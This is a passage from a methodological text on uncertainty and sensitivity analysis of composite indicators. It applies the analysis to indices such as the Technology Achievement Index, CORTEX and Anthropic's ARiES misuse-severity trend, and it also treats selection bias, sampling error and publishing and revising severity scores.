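*Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposes using the two analyses together while an index is being built. It demonstrates this on the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations published in 2001 to compare how well countries create and use technology. The index averages eight indicators, such as patents, Internet use and years of schooling. Nardo and colleagues, who include all three researchers, describe the test in detail.

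They varied five choices at once for 23 countries:

- leaving out one of the eight indicators, or none;
- normalization, by min-max scaling, by z-scores or not at all;
- the way of combining, by a weighted sum, a geometric mean or a method that compares countries two at a time and allows no compensation;
- the weighting method, by a 100-point budget, by pairwise comparison (AHP) or by benefit of the doubt;
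- the person whose weights the program used, out of 20.

Countries moved almost three places on average from their published ranks, and as many as nine in some of the runs that allowed no compensation. Those at the top and bottom stayed roughly where they were, and those in the middle moved the most. The Netherlands, sixth in the published index, also averaged sixth with budget weights and the geometric mean, but 16th with AHP weights and the non-compensatory method. The way of combining scores can change a country's rank by itself. With equal weights, South Korea came fifth under the sum and 16th under the geometric mean, because it had very many patents and very little Internet use.

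The table gives the indices for the average shift in rank. In a second test, Nardo and colleagues assumed that everyone had agreed on a weighted sum. That test covered all 72 countries in the index and added the treatment of missing data as a choice.

| Choice | First test: first-order | First test: total | Sums only: first-order | Sums only: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way of combining | 0.245 | 0.425 | fixed | fixed |
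| Indicator left out | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.214 |
| Person giving the weights | 0.068 | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.592 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Normalization | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Missing data | not varied | not varied | 0.001 | 0.005 |

In the first test, the weighting method had a first-order index of only 4 percent but a total index of 33 percent, because its effect depended on the other choices. An analyst who looked only at the first-order index might have dismissed it. The first-order indices add up to 0.499, so interactions caused about half of the variation. For the ranks of individual countries, interactions caused between 35 percent (the Netherlands) and 73 percent (the United Kingdom) of the variation.

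Some of this interaction comes from how the researchers coded the choices. Benefit of the doubt needs no expert, so when the program picked it, the choice of expert had no effect, and the two choices were bound to interact. The totals are still correct, but they aren't evidence of hidden complexity in the data.

Nardo and colleagues concluded that, if the first test reflected real disagreement among experts, the index would not be a robust measure of technology achievement. The rankings were much more stable once the indicators were always combined as a sum, and the OECD handbook recommends that developers choose how to combine indicators first. That advice suits a misuse score, because a builder with stated reasons for defining severity as a sum with a gate on model contribution can fix that choice in the main test and run a separate test for readers who reject it. The near-zero sensitivity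 indices for normalization transfer less easily, because they describe an average over many countries, and scaling did reorder cases 2, 3 and 4.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The same kind of test now appears in AI governance. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI, with a weight of 0.6 on government policy, 0.1 on the work of civil society groups and 0.3 on general conditions such as the rule of law. An independent audit recomputed the ranking in 47 ways. Forty-two of these were every combination of seven scaling methods, three sets of weights (the index's own, equal and random) and two ways of combining the scores. The other five used only the order of countries on each indicator or group of indicators.

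The auditors tested the choices in combination, so they could find effects that separate tests would have missed. Geometric averages changed the ranking most, especially with equal weights. Scaling mattered little as long as the components were added. Changing the weights had an intermediate effect. Random weights changed the ranking less than equal weights did, because the auditors drew them from a range around the index's own weights.

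Norway is first in every reported version and South Sudan is last, but ranks in the middle of the list are much less certain. China is 42nd, with a reported interval from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa is 77th, with an interval from 48th to 79th. The reported intervals span 5.6 places on average for the top ten countries, 14.4 for those ranked 41st to 50th, and 2.8 for the bottom ten. Some of that pattern is unavoidable, since a country in first or last place can move in only one direction. Even so, readers should hesitate to say that the country in 42nd place governs AI better than the one in 55th. Adeleke and colleagues report that about a third of the countries shift by more than ten places even when only linear scaling and sums are allowed.

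Those intervals are also narrower than the full test would give. They come from 15 of the 47 rankings, all using linear scaling and sums, and drop each country's best and worst ranks, leaving 13. Adeleke and colleagues explain that this is easier to interpret and fits the method they chose for the index. The intervals fairly show how far ranks move if you accept that method, but they leave out geometric averages, which the audit found to have the largest effect.

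The audit also used a modified geometric mean that penalizes low scores less. Many countries have a zero somewhere, so the auditors added 50 to the score of each of the index's three parts, took the geometric mean and subtracted 50. For two equally weighted parts with scores of 80 and 0, the sum-based average is 40 and the plain geometric mean is 0. The modified version gives √(130 × 50) − 50, or 30.6, which is much closer to the sum-based average. The conclusion that the index is "reliable" therefore applies best to the top and bottom of the list, and to readers who accept combining the parts by adding their scores.

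### How a test can reassure falsely

The result of a joint test depends on the ranges chosen for its inputs. In the running example, weights supplied 29 percent of the variance in the gap between cases 2 and 3 when each weight could move by 0.10. If the builder allows only 0.03, their share drops to about 4 percent, and the builder could report that the ranking "hardly depends on the weights". Saltelli and colleagues, citing the economist Edward Leamer, describe how analysts who get an inconveniently wide spread from an honest test may adjust the input ranges until the output looks better. A critic can also make any score look worthless by including alternatives that nobody defends. The ranges for ratings should therefore come from measured disagreement between raters, and the range for weights from what the experts said.

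An input that never varies gets no share of the variation in the results. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores 29 kinds of weakness in AI systems from 0 to 1, including prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that redirect a model) and discriminatory results. The formula first combines likelihood and impact into one number, using a curve that flattens at high values. It then adds that number, weighted 0.35, to five "modifiers" for the setting, regulation, technical exposure, public exposure and remaining risk, each weighted 0.10 or 0.15.

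Muhammad and colleagues simulated ten of the 29 kinds of weakness, with 1,000 random draws for each. Likelihood and impact varied by up to 10 percent around their assigned values, and the modifiers had standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05. The resulting scores had standard deviations of 0.011 to 0.015. Muhammad and colleagues write that several weaknesses "remain firmly in the High tier across all scenarios". That tier runs from 0.70 to 0.84.

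Muhammad and colleagues used their default weights in all those scenarios and left other weightings for future work. They also kept the shape of the curve and the decision to add fixed. The small standard deviations follow almost entirely from the spreads they assumed. Multiplying each modifier's standard deviation by its weight and combining the five results gives 0.010 before likelihood and impact vary. A standard deviation of about 0.01 means only that, if the formula and its weights are right and every input is close to its assigned value, the score is usually within about 0.02 or 0.03 of the one reported.

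Recomputing the published scores with equal weights moves at least eight of the 29 kinds to another tier, an effect the simulation left out. High scores fall and low scores rise. Made-up facts and citations from a model, for example, fall from 0.705 to 0.686, out of the high tier. The order of the kinds stays the same under any weights, because all 29 have the same five modifier values in the demonstration and differ only in likelihood and impact. The five highest-scoring kinds that Muhammad and colleagues simulated stay in the high tier, although the simulation gave no evidence that they would, and their new scores of 0.71 or 0.72 are much closer to the tier's lower limit.

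The simulation also varied likelihood less than the method suggests. Feedback loop abuse, in which people exploit a system that learns from its own effects, has a likelihood of 0 out of 5 because it is rare in the AI Incident Database. Ten percent of zero is zero, so its likelihood was the same in every draw. But Muhammad and colleagues count three such incidents, and a cautious rater might give it a 1. That would move it from the low tier to moderate and raise its score from 0.438 to 0.571, an increase of about twelve times the standard deviation the simulation reported.

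## Decide whether a trend claim is justified

The joint test varied the choices but kept the set of cases fixed. A trend claim compares two sets of cases, so it also depends on how cases got into each set. A developer whose average score has risen from one half-year to the next can check the claim with five tests.

1. The change has the same sign at every weighting in the weight set.
2. It has the same sign at every cut-off that someone might reasonably use.
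3. Raters applied the same standard in both periods.
4. The developer's chances of finding and scoring a severe case, compared with a mild one, stayed the same.
5. The change is larger than sampling error.

The fifth test belongs at the end because, with a large sample, a rise passes it easily even when a new detector caused all of it. Many analysts start with this test because software runs it for them.

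### The same sign at every weighting

Suppose a developer has the following average ratings for two half-years.

| Component | First period | Second period | Change | Weight | Points added to the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor threat | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.35 | −1.75 |
| Model contribution | 4.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 | 0.35 | +5.25 |
| Impact | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Severity score | 43.5 | 45.8 | | | +2.30 |

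The change in an average is linear in the weights, like the gap between two cases, so checking the corners of the weight set is enough. When each weight may move by 0.10, the average rises at all six corners. The smallest rise is 0.3 points, at weights of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, and the largest is 4.3, at 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. The average also rises under the weights of all three invented experts, though by only 0.4 points for the investigator, compared with 4.25 for the head of model safety.

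Average severity can fall instead of rise under weights outside the set. At weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, for example, it falls by 0.7 points. It rises whenever model contribution has more than 25 percent of the weight and falls whenever model contribution has less than 21 percent. Pairwise comparison gave model contribution 16 percent and principal components gave it 13 percent, so the weights from either method would have produced a fall.

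The rise passes the first test, but "misuse became more severe" describes it poorly. Only model contribution rose, while the actors became slightly less threatening and did slightly less harm. If the developer dropped model contribution and rescaled the other two weights, the average would fall by 4.5 points. A better headline is that AI systems contributed more to misuse in the second period. The three component averages should appear next to the total so readers can see this.

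### The same sign at every cut-off

Developers often report the share of cases in a tier instead of an average. The two periods above might have these shares.

| Score at or above | First period | Second period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 88% | +8 |
| 40 | 55% | 64% | +9 |
| 55 | 30% | 31% | +1 |
| 70 | 12% | 8% | −4 |

A developer whose medium tier begins at 40 would report a clear rise, while one that publishes only cases above 70 would report that severe misuse had fallen by a third. Both would be right about their own tier, but they could not claim a general trend. If the share of cases above every cut-off had risen, the second period would have stochastically dominated the first, and the choice of cut-off could not have changed the direction of the trend.

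A developer should fix the cut-off before looking at the second period. Otherwise they can easily choose the tier with the largest change without meaning to.

### The same raters

Raters' standards change over time. An investigator who has seen fifty AI-run intrusions may score the model's contribution lower in the next one than in the first. A language model that grades cases can suddenly start scoring differently when the provider updates it. New anchors, or a new ruling on a difficult case, also change the standards.

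Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents from many contributors, shows how a change in coding can exaggerate a trend. Its analysts changed how they record breaches that involve remote access, and now count some of them under "network" instead of "server". The previous year's edition reported network equipment in 0.3 percent of breaches. Under the new coding, the figure for that year is 1.5 percent, and the latest figure is 5 percent. Comparing the two editions directly would suggest a rise of about 17 times, but with the same coding for both years, the rise is a little over three times.

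Blind re-scoring can show how much of a rise in severity scores comes from a change in the raters' standards. The developer draws random samples of old and new cases, removes dates, model names and earlier scores from the summaries, mixes the two samples, and has the same people or the same frozen grader rate them all. Suppose the first period's cases originally averaged 43.5 and now average 45.0, while the second period's average stays at 45.8. A change in the raters' standards then accounts for 1.5 points of the original 2.3-point rise, leaving a rise of 0.8.

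Re-scoring needs few cases because it compares two ratings of the same case, so differences between cases cancel out. If a typical case moves by 4 points when someone rates it again, re-scoring 100 old cases estimates the drift to within about 0.8 points. Complete blinding is difficult, though, because a summary that mentions a recently released tool reveals the case's period, and removing the mention may remove evidence about the model's contribution.

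Cases must also be compared on evidence gathered over the same length of time. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that incidents with self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to enter the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly press reports. Victims of AI misuse may also come to light months after a ban. Recent cases then look milder than they are, while older cases have had more time for evidence of harm to raise their impact scores. A developer can correct for this by rating every case on what investigators knew a fixed time after the ban, say 90 days.

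### The same selection

Abraham and colleagues separate three reasons why a count of incidents can rise. Each use of AI may have become more harmful, people may be using AI more, or the press may be noticing and reporting more of what happens. A severity score for banned accounts can rise for the same reasons, except that the third depends on the developer's own detection instead of the press.

A comparison over time can be valid even when detection is imperfect. Mengesha and colleagues point out that trends are more robust than absolute numbers as long as the biases stay stable. Suppose 100 severe and 400 mild accounts misuse a model in each half-year, and the developer catches half of each group. It sees 50 severe cases among 250, or 20 percent, in both periods. If a new classifier instead catches 80 of the severe accounts in the second period, and still half of the mild ones, the developer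 sees 80 severe cases among 280, or 29 percent, although the misuse hasn't changed.

The opposite change can have the same result. If automatic systems start banning clumsy attackers within minutes, those accounts leave too little data to score. They drop out of the dataset and the average score of the remaining cases rises, so the trend looks worse even though the safeguards have improved.

Enforcement can change very quickly. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, more than 16 times as many as a year earlier. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how the detection of cyber misuse changed. But because enforcement can change this much, a developer has to demonstrate that its selection of cases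 was stable.

### More than sampling error

The scores of the six invented cases have a standard deviation of 18.6 points. If the two half-years had 100 cases each with the same spread, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be 18.6 × √(2 ÷ 100), or 2.6 points, which is larger than the 2.3-point rise. The developer would need about 500 cases in each period for a rise of this size to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level.

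If a developer scores every case it finds, a claim about only those cases has no sampling error. But readers take a trend to mean that the conditions producing the cases have changed, and with few cases, chance alone can produce a bad half-year.

The calculation treats cases as independent, but they often aren't. Ten accounts that belong to one criminal group provide little more evidence about the trend than one account does. The developer should score them as one case or compute the error by operation.

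A change can also be real and too small to matter. Verizon's analysts found that the share of breaches with a human element had gone from 60 to 62 percent, and decided this needed no explanation. Mengesha and colleagues build this kind of judgement into their method by treating changes within about 5 percent as flat. A builder can set a similar band, in score points, before seeing the new data. Mengesha and colleagues' method can also return "unclassifiable", which is sometimes the right answer for a severity score.

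### The number, the share, the rate and the worst case

Four claims sound alike and need different evidence.

| Claim | What has to stay constant, or be known |
|---|---|
| More severe cases occurred | The chance of catching a severe case |
| A larger share of cases was severe | The chance of catching a severe case relative to a mild one |
| Severe misuse became more common per user | The chance of catching a severe case, plus the number of users |
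| The worst case was worse | The number of cases anyone looked at |

The share of severe cases can rise while their number falls. For example, if a developer scores 600 cases in one half-year and 232 in the next, and the severe share rises from a third to 56 percent, the number of severe cases falls from 200 to about 130.

Claims about the worst case are easy to make because they need only one example from each period, but the largest value in a set tends to grow with the size of the set. If severity scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, the worst of 100 cases will score about 83 on average and the worst of 1,000 about 94. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, says that the upper bound of incident severity appears to be rising, from invented refund policies in 2022 to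 lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. That may well be true, and insurers have good reason to care about it. But people used AI far more in 2025 than in 2022, so worse extremes would have appeared even if each use had stayed equally risky.

### The ARiES trend

Anthropic has made the most prominent trend claim based on a misuse severity score, using ARiES. Guru and colleagues report that 33.5 percent of accounts scored medium or higher in the first six months of their study, and 56.1 percent in the second. They take this to suggest that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. They also conclude that the population of AI-enabled actors is growing and "drifting towards the riskiest activities".

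The calculations below use the published figures and some assumptions that Anthropic could replace with data. The text of the report doesn't give the number of accounts in each half, so the first assumption is that the 832 accounts split evenly, with 416 in each.

**Chance.** With equal halves, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.335 × 0.665 ÷ 416 + 0.561 × 0.439 ÷ 416) = 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. The rise of 22.6 points is almost seven times as large. If the halves were as uneven as 100 and 732, the standard error would be 5.1 points. If the accounts came in groups of four that always landed in the same tier, it would be 6.7. The rise would still be more than three standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it.

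**Size.** If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both halves, the medium cut-off is 0.43 standard deviations above the first half's average and 0.15 below the second half's, so the average rose by 0.58 standard deviations. Statisticians would usually call that a medium-sized effect, though the jump from a third of accounts to more than half makes it look larger.

The trend is almost entirely a shift from low to medium, across a single cut-off. Verizon's report uses an earlier version of the dataset, with 793 accounts from March 2025 to February 2026. Fewer than 1 percent of them, at most seven accounts, were in the high or critical tiers. Anthropic then added a month of data for its own report. Almost all of the accounts in the 56.1 percent are therefore medium. Guru and colleagues similarly write that most actors were low in the first half and medium in the second.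 "Medium or higher" is accurate, but a reader could easily imagine many more dangerous actors than the data contain.

The share of accounts above that cut-off is also sensitive to small changes, because the medium tier begins close to the average score, where accounts are most crowded. Converting the shift into points requires a guess at the standard deviation. If the high tier begins somewhere between 70 and 80, and 1 percent of accounts reach it, a normal distribution around the published mean of 46.8 has a standard deviation of about 10 to 14 points. The shift is then about 6 to 8 points, and each extra point on the average moves another 3 or 4 percent of accounts into the medium tier.

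**Weights and cut-offs.** Guru and colleagues don't publish the trend under other weights, for other cut-offs or for each component. It matters which component rose. They write that the drift did not require the actors to become more skilled, which would suggest that the increase came mostly from the model's contribution and from impact. With so few accounts in the top two tiers, the share at high or above could have moved by only a percentage point or two.

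Claude grades technical sophistication, and safety classifiers supply part of the impact rating. If one version of each scored all 832 summaries at the end of the year, their standards stayed constant. If the classifiers instead scored each account at the time of its activity, any updates to them during the year are part of the trend. To shift the score by 6 to 8 points, classifier drift would have to change the impact rating by roughly a fifth to a quarter of its 30 points. That is a lot for drift alone, though it could explain some of the shift.

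Verizon's report lists the number of detection hits among the signals that Anthropic uses to rate an account's risk, along with technical sophistication and the platform. If more detection hits raise the rating, then adding detectors can raise the rating of an account whose behavior hasn't changed. However, Guru and colleagues don't list detection hits as an ingredient of ARiES, and Verizon's report may describe an earlier version of the rating.

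**Agentic tools.** ARiES gives more points for programmatic access and agentic coding tools than for the chat window. If attackers moved to Claude Code during the year, as many legitimate users did, their scores would have risen even if nothing else about their activity changed. For example, if agentic tools score 10 points more than the chat window and the share of accounts using them rose from 70 to 90 percent, which fits the published average of 80 percent, the average score would rise by 2 points, a quarter to a third of the shift.

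Guru and colleagues found similar risk profiles across interfaces, but they compared different people, so their result doesn't rule this out. Weak attackers using a powerful tool could have the same total as strong attackers using a chat window, even though a weak attacker who switched from chat to that tool would gain points. Anthropic could find out by giving every account the same interface points and recomputing both shares.

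It is reasonable to treat the move to agentic tools as a real increase in danger and include it in the score, in which case the rise is genuine. The finding would then be that attackers have adopted the same tools as everyone else, which is a different and less surprising claim than the published one.

**Selection.** Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase. As evidence that the change is real, they cite a rise in accounts asking for help inside networks that the attackers had already entered. Account discovery, in which an attacker lists the user accounts on a network, rose by 8.9 percent from the first half to the second, and automated exfiltration (copying data out by script) rose by 6.2 percent. Development of malware and other tools fell by 12 percent, and phishing fell by 8.6 percent.

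These changes all point in the expected direction. But they come from the same selected accounts, so a detector that had improved at spotting activity inside networks would produce them too. They are also small. Guru and colleagues found no technique that marked high-risk accounts as strongly as lateral movement, and accounts with it scored 10.5 points more than those without it. If the 8.9 and 6.2 percent are percentage points of all accounts, which is the generous reading, and each technique adds the full 10.5 points, together they would raise the average by 0.15 × 10.5, or about 1.6 points of the 6-to-8-point rise. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves. Most of the rise must therefore come from something else, such as greater autonomy within the same techniques, higher interface points or a change in which accounts the team scored.

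That last possibility is hard to dismiss, because the team chose these accounts for having enough detail to map their techniques. An attacker who works inside a victim's network through an agent leaves long records of commands and results, while someone who asks a chatbot for a phishing email leaves a few lines. Any change in what counted as enough detail, or in how well the team could extract it, would affect the two groups differently.

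The odds that a scored account was medium or higher rose from 0.50 (0.335 ÷ 0.665) in the first half to 1.28 (0.561 ÷ 0.439) in the second, a factor of about 2.5. Selection alone would have produced this whole rise, with no change in the true mix of accounts, if the chance of catching and choosing a medium-or-higher account, relative to a low one, had also risen by a factor of about 2.5.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 accounts at medium severity or above and 2,000 at low severity in each half-year. In the first half, the team finds and documents 14 percent of each group, or 140 and 280 accounts, so 33 percent of the documented accounts are medium or above. In the second half, it documents 23.4 percent of the medium-or-above group and 9.2 percent of the low group, or 234 and 184 accounts, and the share rises to 56 percent. The team scores about 420 accounts each time, and nothing in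 either half's data looks unusual on its own.

None of this shows that selection caused the rise. A 2.5-fold change within a year is substantial, and there are good independent reasons to think that attackers were doing more with AI agents by early 2026, but the published figures don't separate the two explanations. They support the claim that, among the banned accounts Anthropic could document, a larger share scored medium or higher in the second half, and that the difference was larger than chance would likely produce. Anthropic stays closer to this claim in its shorter companion piece than in the full report, writing only of "evidence consistent with" AI increasing the threat level of attackers.

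The claim that the number of actors is growing is less well supported. Guru and colleagues state it in their first key finding, but the supporting figures are shares, not counts. A count for each half-year would help only if the team's capacity to map accounts had stayed the same, because the team banned more accounts than the 832 it could map.

Data that Anthropic did not select could confirm or weaken the trend. Verizon's analysts compared the ways into a network for which attackers sought AI help with the ways breaches begin. Phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted ways in, but the share of breaches that begin with phishing has barely changed for years. Exploited software flaws made up 32 percent, and they have become the most common way into victims' networks, at 31 percent of breaches, which the analysts call concerning. Verizon's breach data end in October 2025, only about two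 months into the second half of the period Anthropic studied, so they can't be used to test the rise.

### Collections of notable or reported cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A change in average severity scores between the three 2025 reports and this one would therefore mostly reflect which cases Anthropic chose to publish.

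The choice of cases affects the report's own trend statements. One is that AI has become increasingly autonomous in cyber operations, based on AI having directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations described. If investigators pick cases for novelty and autonomy is new, most of the chosen cases will involve autonomy, regardless of how common it is across all misuse.

A single well-documented operation is enough to prove that something can happen. The report describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys who kept up a campaign against several victims. Anthropic's investigators say this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. If they are right, at least one lone attacker can now do it. Because the report's cases were chosen, they don't show how many others can.

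The AI Incident Tracker has the advantage of a constant rater, because one language-model pipeline classifies every report in the AI Incident Database. MIT publishes several trends from it. For example, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell.

The public and subject experts submit the reports voluntarily, which makes trends hard to interpret. MIT warns of sampling bias and calls the trends indicative. Reports about generated images, video and voices now make up around half of the total, and their growth pushes down the share of everything else. If 40 of 100 reports concern lack of capability one year and 60 of 300 do in a later year, the share halves while the number rises by half. So the falling share of reports about lack of capability doesn't show that AI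 systems fail less often.

Sometimes one disclosure changes a whole series. Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two reports for 2024, with an estimated harm count of two, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated count between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 12 concerned individual people. The rest were safety tests and composite accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. A chart of the estimated harm counts would show at least a 5,000-fold rise, much of it reflecting what organisations decided to publish in 2025.

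Trend claims from such collections can also gain authority as others repeat them. Abraham and colleagues recount that the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues found no statistical model adequate alone, so they propose that panels of experts judge what stage a type of harm has reached, with the corrected data as one input.

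### Hold selection constant, or limit what it could have done

A developer has much better options than an outsider because it controls the detectors and holds the records.

**Fixed detection rules.** The developer keeps one version of its detectors unchanged, runs it on both periods, and bases the trend only on the cases it flags. It also runs new detectors, but counts their extra cases separately. Suppose that in the same month the old detectors find 300 cases, 33 percent of them medium severity or higher, and the new detectors find 500, 45 percent of them medium or higher. Switching detectors alone would then raise that share by 12 percentage points. Attackers learn to avoid old detectors, so a fixed set catches fewer of the capable attackers each year and may hide a real rise.

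**Random samples.** A threat-intelligence team will rightly spend most of its time on the worst accounts, but it can also score a small random sample of all flagged accounts, however little detail they contain, entering unknown ratings as intervals. The two groups need different weights in the average. Suppose the team scores all 200 accounts that look serious and finds 120 at medium or above. It also scores a random 200 of the other 10,000 and finds 10. Each of these sampled accounts stands for 50, so the 10 represent about 500. The estimated share at medium or above is 620 out of 10,200, or about 6 percent. Pooling the 400 scored accounts without weights would give 32.5 percent.

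A random sample of flagged accounts still leaves out misuse the detectors missed. Sampling ordinary traffic would fill that gap in principle, but severe misuse is so rare that the sample would have to be enormous, and reading it would intrude on the privacy of many innocent users.

**Bounds.** For past periods, the developer can work out how large a change in selection would cancel the trend. The table shows the results for the ARiES figures. The first column is the factor by which the relative odds of catching and choosing a medium-or-higher account may have grown, and the second is the share of such accounts that the second half would have had without that growth.

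| Growth in relative odds of selection | Adjusted share, second half | Rise from 33.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 56.1% | 22.6 points |
| 1.5 | 46.0% | 12.5 points |
| 2 | 39.0% | 5.5 points |
| 2.5 | 33.8% | 0.3 points |
| 3 | 29.9% | A fall of 3.6 points |

When sampling error is included, the rise is no longer distinguishable from zero once selection has changed by a factor of about 1.9. A reader who thinks selection can't have changed that much should accept the rise, but one who thinks it could have tripled has no reason to.

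Without any assumption about how accounts were selected for scoring, the limits on the true share are very wide. If the team scored a fraction *s* of all banned cyber accounts and found a share *p* at medium or above, the true share lies between *s* × *p* (if every unscored account was low) and *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) (if none was). With a fifth of the accounts scored in each half, the true share could be from 7 to 87 percent in the first half and from 11 to 91 percent in the second. The team could be certain of the rise only if it had scored more than 82 percent of the accounts in both halves.

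Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty considerably by having a frozen grader assign a rough severity tier to every account it banned for cyber misuse during the year, including those with too little detail for the full analysis. Comparing the tiers of accounts chosen for the full analysis with those of the rest, in each half of the year, would show how much choosing well-documented accounts favoured serious ones and whether that changed. This comparison would not show how the detectors' reach changed, but running the current detectors over any older records Anthropic still has would give at least a partial answer.

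## Publish the score and revise it without breaking the series

Almost every test so far needs the ratings of individual cases, and only Anthropic has those for ARiES. Readers can repeat the tests on a published score only if the builder also publishes what went into it.

| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Anchors and rulings on difficult cases | Rate a sample summary and compare the result |
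| Component ratings for each case, without names and with U for unknown | Recompute every score and look for dominance |
| Weights and the weight set | Check the corners, or try other weights |
| Cut-offs | Count the cases that change tier |
| Selection rules, and how many cases investigators found and scored in each period | Work out how far selection could explain a trend |
| Version number | Tell whether two scores are comparable |

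The component ratings are the most important part to publish. For ARiES they would come to 2,496 numbers, three for each of the 832 accounts, and readers could use them to compare the two half-years component by component. Guru and colleagues anonymized their data so that nobody can identify the actors, and the same could be done with the ratings.

A single version number should cover the anchors, the weights, the cut-offs and the grading model, because a change to any of them can change a score.

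### What to withhold, and what to publish instead

Some of this information could help attackers or expose victims. If an anchor gives points for a particular way of evading detection, attackers learn what investigators notice. If a case has an impact score of 10 and is dated to a week when one hospital was in the news, readers can identify the hospital. Readers can also work out the components of an extreme score, such as the 100 for GTG-1002.

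Small changes solve many of these problems. The builder can give the half-year instead of the date, wait to publish until an investigation has closed, and describe detection signals only in general terms while an outside auditor reads the full anchors.

If individual ratings have to stay private, the builder can publish the mean and variance of each component and the covariance of each pair. With three components, that is nine numbers per period. For the six cases, the means are 5.5 for actor threat, 5.83 for model contribution and 4.83 for impact, and the variances are 6.25, 4.47 and 7.81. The covariances are −0.25 between actor threat and model contribution, 5.58 between actor threat and impact, and 1.64 between model contribution and impact. A reader can then compute the average score under any weights, and its variance:

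variance of *S* = 100 × [*w*ₐ² var(*a*) + *w*ₘ² var(*m*) + *w*ᵢ² var(*i*) + 2*w*ₐ*w*ₘ cov(*a*, *m*) + 2*w*ₐ*w*ᵢ cov(*a*, *i*) + 2*w*ₘ*w*ᵢ cov(*m*, *i*)]

For example, at weights of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, the average is 54.5, the standard deviation is 18.0, and the effective weight of model contribution is 34 percent, compared with 20 percent at the baseline. With nine numbers for each half-year and the number of cases, a reader can check whether an average rose at every weighting and whether the rise is larger than sampling error.

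They aren't enough to rank cases or count the cases in each tier, so the builder has to do those calculations privately and publish the results, such as the tier counts at each corner of the weight set.

Published averages can also reveal the score of a single case. If the average impact is 4.00 across 20 cases and 4.24 after one more is added, the new case's impact is 21 × 4.24 − 20 × 4.00, or 9. Publishing averages for whole periods instead of running averages prevents this, and so does a minimum group size. Canada's statistical office set a minimum for its crime index because small places gave unstable values. *The Methodology of the Police-Reported Crime Severity Index* (Babyak, Alavi and colleagues, 2009) describes a rule against publishing the index for places with fewer than 1,000 people and a warning on any figure for places with fewer than 5,000.

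### A results statement for the six cases

A published result should claim only what the tests support. For the running example it could read like this:

> Case 1 is the most severe of the six cases, case 5 is fifth and case 6 is last. This holds at every weighting that gives each component between 25 and 45 percent of the total. Cases 2, 3 and 4 share places two to four because their order depends on the weights. Cases 1 and 4 reach the high tier (55 or more) at every weighting in this range, cases 2 and 3 at some, and cases 5 and 6 at none. These results use version 1.0 of the rubric and weights.

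The three cases that share places two to four are not necessarily equally severe. A reader with firm views about the weights can easily put them in order using the published ratings. The builder should list them by case number, because readers would take a list sorted by baseline score as a ranking.

The statement covers disagreement about weights but not rating errors. With the error ranges from the joint test, case 5 scores higher than case 3 in about one draw in seven. The builder should add that result to the statement, or give the places as "probably fifth" and "last".

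### What goes wrong when the weights change

Builders will sometimes have good reasons to revise the weights. For instance, if attackers hand more of their work to AI agents, the experts may decide that model contribution should count for more than 35 percent. Suppose the developer with the two half-years in the previous section changes its weights from 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 to 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30.

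| Weights | First period | Second period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old in both periods | 43.5 | 45.8 | +2.3 |
| New in both periods | 42.5 | 46.8 | +4.3 |
| Old in the first, new in the second | 43.5 | 46.8 | +3.3 |

If the developer continues its chart with the new weights, readers see a rise of 3.3 points. Of this, 2.3 points come from the change in the cases and 1.0 from the new weights. If the new weights are taken as the standard, the cases instead account for 4.3 points and the weights for −1.0. Both breakdowns are correct, so the developer should publish the first two rows of the table and leave out the third.

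The new weights also move individual cases. In the running example, case 2 falls below the cut-off of 55 and case 3 rises above it. A newspaper that correctly reported case 2 as high risk under version 1.0 would be wrong under version 2.0.

### Re-score, overlap or chain-link

If the developer has kept the component ratings, the best way to handle new weights is to re-score all past cases. A computer can re-score 832 stored accounts in a moment, and every score then means the same thing. Because this changes published numbers, the old series should remain available, unchanged, under its own version number. A change of anchors is harder to apply to past cases because raters need the case records again, and the developer may have deleted those to protect privacy.

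An overlap is a period that the developer scores under both versions so that readers can see the size of the break. A single overlap can mislead because the size of the break can change from one period to the next. With these two sets of weights, the new average minus the old one equals average model contribution minus average actor threat, which was 4.0 − 5.0 = −1.0 in the first period and 5.5 − 4.5 = +1.0 in the second. A reader who saw only the first period under both versions would conclude that the new weights lower scores by a point, although they raised them by a point in the second. The developer can prevent this mistake by scoring two periods under both versions or by publishing the component averages for every period.

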